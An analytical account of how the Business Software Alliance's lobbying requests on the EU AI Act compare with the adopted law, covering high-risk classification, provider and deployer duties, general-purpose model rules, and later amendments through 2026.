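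On 20 September 2023, BSA published a paper for the trilogues. This account of it relies only on two short press reports. BSA asked for a concept of high risk that offered "the necessary flexibility and legal certainty" and for a precise definition of high-risk uses, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Business Software Alliance calls on co-legislators to clarify certain definitions* (2023). *BSA Releases Position Paper on EU AI Act in Advance of Trilogues* (Clasen and Tar, 2023) adds that BSA wanted a definition of AI "in line with other global partners". Neither report mentions general-purpose AI, so it is unclear from them whether BSA still wanted to exclude it.

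Nine days later, BSA signed a letter from about fifteen associations, led by CCIA Europe, which represents computer and internet companies. The associations accepted possible rules for general-purpose AI and foundation models, but wanted them to apply only to high-risk applications rather than the underlying technology. They also asked the negotiators to let developers prohibit high-risk uses or limit their liability for what third parties did, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023). This was the kind of opt-out that Gebru and colleagues had called a loophole. The associations also called for the "sharing of relevant information throughout the AI value chain". In the text of the letter published by BVDW (2023), a German digital industry association, they also asked for support for open-source AI.

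The negotiators discussed foundation models on 24 October without agreement, and scheduled the next political meeting for 6 December. On 27 November, BSA and five other associations (CCIA, Developers Alliance, DOT Europe, eco and ITI) published the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023). They repeated that the proposals were inconsistent with a risk-based approach, but this time they did not ask the EU to reject them. They wanted changes to how the EU would classify models, what it would require on copyright, and how companies would share information. They also asked for "co-regulation", in which companies and outside experts would help work out the obligations.

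Their first objection was to a separate tier for models that were "highly capable" or had "high impact". They said the criteria were not clearly linked to the risk of the systems companies would build with these models. They also said any technical threshold should come only after a thorough review of the science and consultation with industry, academics and civil society.

The presidency's compromise text from the next day, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), contains one possible version of such a tier, in which a model could qualify as posing "systemic risk" through its capabilities or its reach. A model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training had taken more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations by a computer), and significant reach if at least 10,000 registered business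 users in the EU had access to it.

The objection is strong against the second threshold, because a modest model inside a popular office program could have 10,000 business users without being dangerous. BSA's members sold that kind of software. The objection is weaker against the first threshold. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but the tier was meant for dangers that come from a model's capabilities, including risks to national security and public health, and these can arise outside the uses on the high-risk list. A provider could also argue that its model was an exception. The associations and their critics partly agreed on measurement. Gebru and colleagues had written that no stable standard existed for evaluating such models, and they too wanted wide consultation, but they concluded that regulators should scrutinise developers more broadly rather than wait.

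On copyright, the associations argued that EU law already dealt with training data. Article 4 of the Copyright Directive allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rightsholder has opted out. They added that new duties did not belong in a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, and that nobody had assessed their impact. The complaint about the missing assessment was fair, since the Commission's 2021 proposal contained no such rules. But the presidency's text mostly supported the existing opt-out, by requiring providers to have a policy for respecting it and to publish a summary of the content they had trained on. Without such a summary, a photographer or publisher who had opted out would find it hard to learn whether a company had used their work anyway.

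BSA's position changed most clearly on information sharing. The French draft of May 2022 required developers to give other providers the information they needed, and BSA asked the EU to reject the proposals that contained this duty. Quattrocchi told Tech Monitor that year only that the Act should encourage "coordination along the AI value chain". By November 2023, BSA was asking for a version of the duty. The six associations wanted the Act to "formalize a mechanism" for sharing information between the providers of foundation models and deployers, including on "model capabilities and limitations".

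The associations did not specify what the mechanism should contain. They did not mention training data, which the maker of a CV-screening tool would need to know about for its own documentation, or say whether a developer could refuse a request for information in order to protect its trade secrets. The presidency's more specific text required developers to provide documentation that gave companies building on a model "a good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations and enabled them to comply with the Act, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The text's similarity to the associations' request is weak evidence of their influence, because for eighteen months the Council's drafts had already contained a duty to share information.

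## How the adopted law compares with BSA's requests

The European Parliament and the Council signed the AI Act as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 on 13 June 2024. BSA got most of the drafting changes it wanted in the rules for high-risk systems. It failed to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act, though most developers received lighter duties than those BSA had protested in September 2022.

Its main requests fared as follows. They date from August 2021 unless the table gives another year.

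| Subject | BSA's request | Adopted law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI, Art. 3(1) | Leave out software that people do not usually call AI | No list of techniques; the system must infer how to produce its output | Changed as BSA asked |
| High-risk uses, Art. 6(3) and Annex III | Describe scenarios, not sectors | Exemption for minor tasks and narrower wording on task allocation, but several new uses | Partly met |
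| Risk management, Art. 9 | Cover only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Covers only those risks | Changed as BSA asked |
| Data quality, Art. 10(3) | Drop the demand for error-free, complete data | Error-free and complete "to the best extent possible" | Changed as BSA asked |
| Sensitive data for bias checks, Art. 10(5) | An explicit legal basis | A basis for providers of high-risk systems only | Partly met |
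| Human oversight, Art. 14(4) | Drop "fully understand" | "Properly understand" | Changed as BSA asked |
| Who becomes the provider, Art. 25 | The company that puts general-purpose AI to a high-risk use, not the AI's developer | That company, but the developer must help it unless it has ruled out such uses | Partly met |
| Deployers, Arts. 26–27 | A larger part in managing risk | More duties, and an impact assessment for some | Changed as BSA asked |
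| Self-assessment, Art. 43 | Keep it | Kept for every heading in Annex III except biometrics | Already in the 2021 proposal |
| General-purpose models, Arts. 51–55 | No special rules (2022); no tier based on capability (2023) | Rules for all such models, and a stricter tier | Rejected |
| Information for firms that build on a model, Art. 53(1)(b) | Reject the drafts that required it (2022); create a formal mechanism (2023) | Developers must supply documentation | Changed as BSA asked in 2023 |
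| Copyright, Art. 53(1)(c)–(d) | No new duties (2023) | A copyright policy and a public summary of training content | Rejected |
| Source code, Art. 74(13) | No access for authorities | Access as a last resort | Partly met |

### The rules for high-risk systems

The final definition of AI has no list of techniques. An AI system is a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*. Under Recital 12, the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. A program that rejects job applicants by fixed rules probably counted as AI under the 2021 draft but is probably outside the Act now.

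The change to the data requirement was a smaller concession than it looks, because the Commission had already softened the requirement in a recital. The legislators put a similar qualification into Article 10(3) itself. They also moved breaches of the data rules out of the highest bracket of fines, which lowered the maximum from €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover to €15 million or 3%. Article 14 now requires that the people overseeing a system can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". The new wording matters little in practice, because the draft had applied the duty only as circumstances required.

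BSA got a mixed result on the list of high-risk uses. Legislators narrowed some entries but added emotion recognition, the pricing of life and health insurance, and systems intended to influence elections. They also created an exemption in Article 6(3) for listed systems that pose no significant risk. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, and must document its reasons and register the system.

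### The call-routing example

BSA considered one Annex III entry too broad because it covered software that routes phone calls to staff, including "predictive behavioral routing". The Commission's proposal listed AI intended "for task allocation", so AI that assigned calls to employees would have been high-risk however it worked. The final version covers AI intended "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics".

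The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat availability and required professional accreditation as neutral criteria, and this entry does not cover systems that use only such criteria. A program could therefore pass each call to the next free agent, or route a bank's investment questions to licensed advisers, without being covered. It is less clear whether a program could send Polish-speaking callers to agents who speak Polish, because language is relevant to the job but the guidelines warn that a neutral criterion must not be a proxy for nationality or ethnicity.

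Predictive routing is different if it draws on agents' past work. The guidelines count responsiveness to customers, reliability and performance ratings as personal traits or characteristics. One of their high-risk examples is a scheduler that ranks shop or warehouse workers by punctuality and ratings and gives the best performers the most important shifts. Predictive routing assigns calls in much the same way. A system that scores agents would probably also fall under the part of the same entry that covers monitoring and evaluating workers.

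The seller might then turn to the exemption. Under Article 6(3), in the European Commission's *Article 6*, the system must do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work a person has already finished
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make

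Under the draft guidelines, a system that scores or ranks does not count as performing a narrow procedural task, even if its job is to connect calls. The seller could not avoid this just by letting a supervisor override the software or by putting the scoring into a separate module.

Under Article 6(3), a listed system that profiles people is "always" high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour or performance at work. Software that predicts which agent will deal best with a caller profiles the agents, so it is high-risk even if each call is trivial.

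The rule does not catch every router that profiles somebody. If the software profiles only the callers and treats the agents as interchangeable, it does not allocate work by the workers' traits. This entry in Annex III then does not apply, and the profiling rule covers only systems that Annex III lists. (Inferring callers' emotions from their voices could make the system high-risk under the biometrics heading.)

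BSA got what it wanted on ordinary call routing but not on the kind it had named, at least where that kind relies on agents' records. The distinction is sensible because the kind BSA named can affect agents' pay. The guidelines are only a draft, but the profiling rule is part of the Act.

### Providers and deployers

BSA's main amendment in 2021 concerned customers that put general-purpose AI to a high-risk use. Article 25(1)(c) of the final text, published by the Council of the EU, comes close to what BSA wanted. If a company gives an AI system, including a general-purpose one, a new purpose that makes it high-risk, that company replaces the original provider as the system's provider.

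The original provider still has to "closely cooperate", supply the necessary information and give reasonable technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". In September 2023, BSA and other associations had asked for developers to be able to prohibit high-risk uses, and this exception gives developers a reason to do so.

An employer that subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot and instructs it to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to meet all the requirements for one. If the chatbot's maker has ruled out high-risk uses, Article 25(2) gives the employer no right to the maker's help. A large employer might build its own tool instead, but a small one would probably have to give up the idea or break the law.

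BSA also wanted suppliers of tools and components not to count as providers. The Act generally does not treat them as providers, but Article 25(4) requires them to sign a written agreement with the provider of the high-risk system on the information and assistance that provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets, but only in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3. Paragraph 3 is about product manufacturers and requires no disclosure, so the drafters probably meant to refer to paragraph 4.

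Deployers clearly have more duties under the adopted law than under the 2021 proposal. Under Article 26, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and ensure that input data they control is "sufficiently representative" as well as relevant. They must keep logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and most people have a right to know when such a system helps make decisions about them.

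Article 27 adds a requirement to assess the effects on fundamental rights. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary company that uses AI to screen CVs does not have to do this assessment. BSA had proposed impact assessments in 2020, for developers as well as deployers.

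### General-purpose models and source code

The Council's 2022 position would have let the Commission extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. The adopted law instead regulates general-purpose models. Most developers of these models must write technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They do not have to assess every high-risk use a customer might find.

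The adopted law addresses BSA's best argument from 2022, the example of the customisable document tool. The tool's developer now has no high-risk duties unless it intends the tool for a listed use, and no duties under Articles 51–55 unless it supplies its own general-purpose model. Lawmakers rejected BSA's request to leave general-purpose AI alone, but the law is much closer to BSA's position than the draft BSA had attacked.

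BSA did worse on the stricter tier for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This is a tenth of the threshold in the presidency's text of November 2023, so the tier covers more models. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. If the argument fails, the provider must test the model, including by simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The figure of 10,000 business users remains only in the criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model itself. The associations' request for "co-regulation" is partly reflected in Article 56, which provides for codes of practice drawn up with the participation of industry and others.

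The duty to inform other firms fills part of the gap in the CV-screening example. Annex XII requires the model's developer to describe, where applicable, the type and origin of the training data and how it prepared the data. The tool's builder can use this description in its own documentation, though it still cannot inspect the data, and the developer may protect its trade secrets. Unlike the duty in Article 25(2), this one still applies when the developer forbids high-risk uses. The Act allows that kind of opt-out, which Gebru and colleagues had called a loophole, for finished systems but not for models.

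The adopted law still lets authorities access the source code of high-risk systems. As in the 2021 draft, they must make a reasoned request and show that access is necessary. They must now also have found that tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation were "exhausted or proved insufficient". This narrows the power, but BSA had wanted it removed. Article 92 also lets the Commission request source code when it evaluates a general-purpose model, a power that was not in the 2021 proposal.

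### BSA's verdicts

BSA welcomed the deal at every stage. In its statement on the political agreement, BSA (2023) congratulated the institutions and said the remaining technical details would be "fundamental", but did not praise or criticise any particular provision.

On 2 February 2024, when the member states' deputy ambassadors approved the text, BSA said in *AI Act Helps Build Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the Act reflected "several priorities that BSA has advocated globally". BSA named the risk-based approach, duties that depend on a company's role, and a definition of AI in line with the work of international partners. After the Parliament's vote on 13 March, BSA commended the Parliament in *Closer and Stronger* (2024) and turned to the guidelines and secondary legislation still to come.

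None of these statements mentioned the general-purpose rules. Matteo Quattrocchi, BSA's policy director, had mentioned them in BSA's February blog post *Ambition Is the Word*. Under the heading "A Risk-Based Approach – for Almost All AI", he wrote that the Act had come to include rules for general-purpose models "regardless of the risk they may pose". That is accurate for the basic documentation and copyright duties, but less so for the stricter tier. That tier is based on risk, although the risk comes from a model's capabilities and reach rather than from a particular use.

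The post also said that a company deploying a general-purpose model in a high-risk setting "bears responsibility for compliance with the Act". BSA had asked for nearly this in 2021. The post's statement is a reasonable summary of Article 25, but it leaves out that the model's developer still has its own duties.

### What BSA caused

BSA's requests may not have influenced the final law even where the two match, and many others asked for the same things. On 6 August 2021, the date of BSA's notice, seven national AI associations called the definition of AI too broad in the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). A month later, DOT Europe (2021), an association of internet companies, asked for clearer definitions and objected to "impractical provisions on training datasets". In October 2022, the news site Euractiv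 reported on a US government paper that asked for a narrower definition, a wider exemption for general-purpose AI and risk assessment of individual cases. Microsoft and Google also lobbied on their own behalf for lighter rules on general-purpose AI.

BSA asked in September 2023 for a definition of AI in line with that of "other global partners", but this request can't have led the Parliament to adopt the OECD's definition. The Parliament had already adopted it by then, according to Arnold & Porter's *European Parliament Adopts Its Version of AI Act* (2023). The joint paper that BSA had signed early in 2023 is a more plausible influence, since it mentioned the OECD and came before the Parliament's vote. But it had thirteen other signatories, and a shared international definition had an obvious appeal for legislators anyway.

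Some changes also suited BSA's opponents. Both BSA and civil rights groups wanted more duties for deployers, BSA because this would take some of the burden off developers, and civil rights groups because deployers decide how to use a system on real people. The deployer duties in Article 26 could therefore have resulted from lobbying by either side, or by neither.

The best evidence of BSA's influence would be an amendment that followed its distinctive wording. There is little to compare, because BSA's 2021 paper seldom proposed wording and the final compromises were negotiated in closed trilogues. The strongest candidate is BSA's amendment on general-purpose AI, because Article 25(1)(c) uses the same mechanism. But Google and Microsoft had an interest in the same result, and the draft already had a rule for companies that changed a system's purpose.

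In October 2023, DOT Europe (2023) urged the trilogue negotiators to treat profiling as high-risk only if it had significant legal effects on people. The final text has no such limit, so predictive call routing cannot use the exemption from high-risk classification.

In November 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI that year: 84 with companies and trade associations, twelve with civil society groups and one with academics. These figures show that business had far more access, but they do not measure its influence. They cover only meetings that officials disclosed, and leave out meetings with junior staff, most emails and phone calls, and lobbying of national governments, which wrote the Council's drafts. They also treat industry as one group, although small firms and the makers of large models disagreed about who should bear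 the law's obligations. The count does not measure how much of any change was due to BSA rather than its members or allies.

### Changes since adoption

In July 2025, BSA (2025) asked the Commission to base its guidelines on high-risk systems on a system's intended purpose, protect trade secrets and explain what counts as a substantial modification. The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. The draft does rely on intended purpose, but its reading of the exemption in Article 6(3) is narrow. Meanwhile, BSA (2026) joined an industry call for the EU to agree quickly on an "AI omnibus", a law to simplify the Act. It was disappointed by the deal of 7 May. In BSA's *EU AI Simplification Effort Falls Short of Commission’s Ambition* (2026), its policy director Hadrien Valembois counted only two true simplifications, the delay for high-risk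 systems and the exemption for machinery. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) was adopted in June and signed on 8 July. It postpones the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including call routing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also narrows the definition of "safety component", which BSA had called unclear in 2021, and expands the legal basis for using sensitive data to address bias so that it covers deployers and AI that is not high-risk. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* specifies the help that an original provider must give a company that takes over its role, including technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, but a provider that has ruled out high-risk uses still does not have to give this help.
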